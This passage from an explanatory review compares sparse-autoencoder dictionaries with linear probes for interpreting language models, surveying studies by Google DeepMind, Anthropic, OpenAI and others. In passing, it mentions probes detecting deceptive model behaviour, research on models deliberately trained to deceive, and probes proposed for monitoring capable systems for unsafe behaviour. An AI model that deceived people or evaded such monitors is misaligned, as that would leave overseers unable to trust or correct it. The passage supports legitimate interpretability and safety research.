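The most closely related study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), covered many more datasets. It tested dictionary probes under difficult conditions, such as little training data, many wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. On average, they did worse than ordinary logistic regression in each of these conditions. They did better on some datasets, so the researchers also tried choosing the best method for each dataset. Including dictionary probes among the options gave no consistent improvement.

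The same study casts doubt on the use Google DeepMind had found most promising. Dictionary features did reveal faults in datasets, including many wrong labels in a widely used grammar test. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar faults by reading the text that most strongly activated an ordinary linear probe. They report in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that dictionaries repeatedly looked promising until the team built a stronger baseline and the advantage disappeared. They had hoped the dictionaries would do better, so bias against them is an unlikely explanation. However, this evidence is not entirely separate from Google DeepMind's, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both studies.

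AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tested dictionaries for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. Farrell and colleagues tested whether dictionaries can make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Smith and colleagues cite both as negative results, along with work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than dictionary probes.

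Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, however, found that dictionary features had a slight advantage in classifiers for detecting the misuse of biology. They took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is scattered over many words. Google DeepMind found that this made little difference on its task, possibly because Gemma had already gathered the relevant information at the end of the user's message. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes with a small attention mechanism could also combine evidence from different words, and that dictionaries didn't consistently beat these probes.

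The earlier successes were hard to generalise from. Marks and colleagues used dictionary features to find and remove a bias in a classifier. Working with few labelled examples, Karvonen and colleagues used them to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text. As *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* points out, each such study examined a single case, and some compared dictionaries with simpler methods more carefully than others.

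A better defence of dictionaries is that these tests mostly measure the wrong thing. A linear probe finds only what someone already knows to look for, while a dictionary might reveal something nobody thought of, like the base64 feature for encoded text. Smith and colleagues largely accepted this argument. They were most hopeful about using dictionaries to investigate strange behaviour in models, and mentioned promising early results in auditing models and suggesting hypotheses about collections of text. But success at finding the unexpected is hard to measure, and one striking discovery doesn't show that dictionaries find such things more often than simpler methods.

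Smith and colleagues also thought some of the faults might be fixable. Matryoshka autoencoders, which change the training loss only slightly, seemed to reduce feature absorption considerably. The team recommended that researchers spend less effort on small gains in reconstruction and sparsity, and more on specific faults such as feature absorption.

### Where the groups stand now

Google DeepMind drew back from trying to perfect dictionaries. In March 2025, its interpretability team said it would turn to comparing related models, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. It also recommended linear probes as a low-compute way to monitor the most capable systems for unsafe behaviour. Google continued to supply dictionaries, releasing Gemma Scope 2 later that year. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026)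 describes it as a set of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

OpenAI's newer interpretability work, on weight-sparse transformers, doesn't use a separate dictionary. But these models are small and purpose-built, so they don't yet replace dictionaries for studying a model like GPT-4.

Anthropic has remained the most committed of the three. It was still publishing improvements to dictionary training in January 2025, two months before its work on circuit tracing, and its 2026 study of interference weights examined how dictionary features affect a small model's output. It has shifted its emphasis from collecting features to tracing how they affect one another.

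Published dictionaries have let researchers outside the companies study the method without a large budget, and much of the recent work is critical. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) note the growing number of negative results on practical tasks and report that autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of the true features in one test on synthetic data. Other researchers, including Arora and colleagues, are returning to neurons. A linear probe is usually the better choice for a property that researchers can already label. Dictionaries are still used mainly to explore what a model represents when researchers have no list of things to look for.
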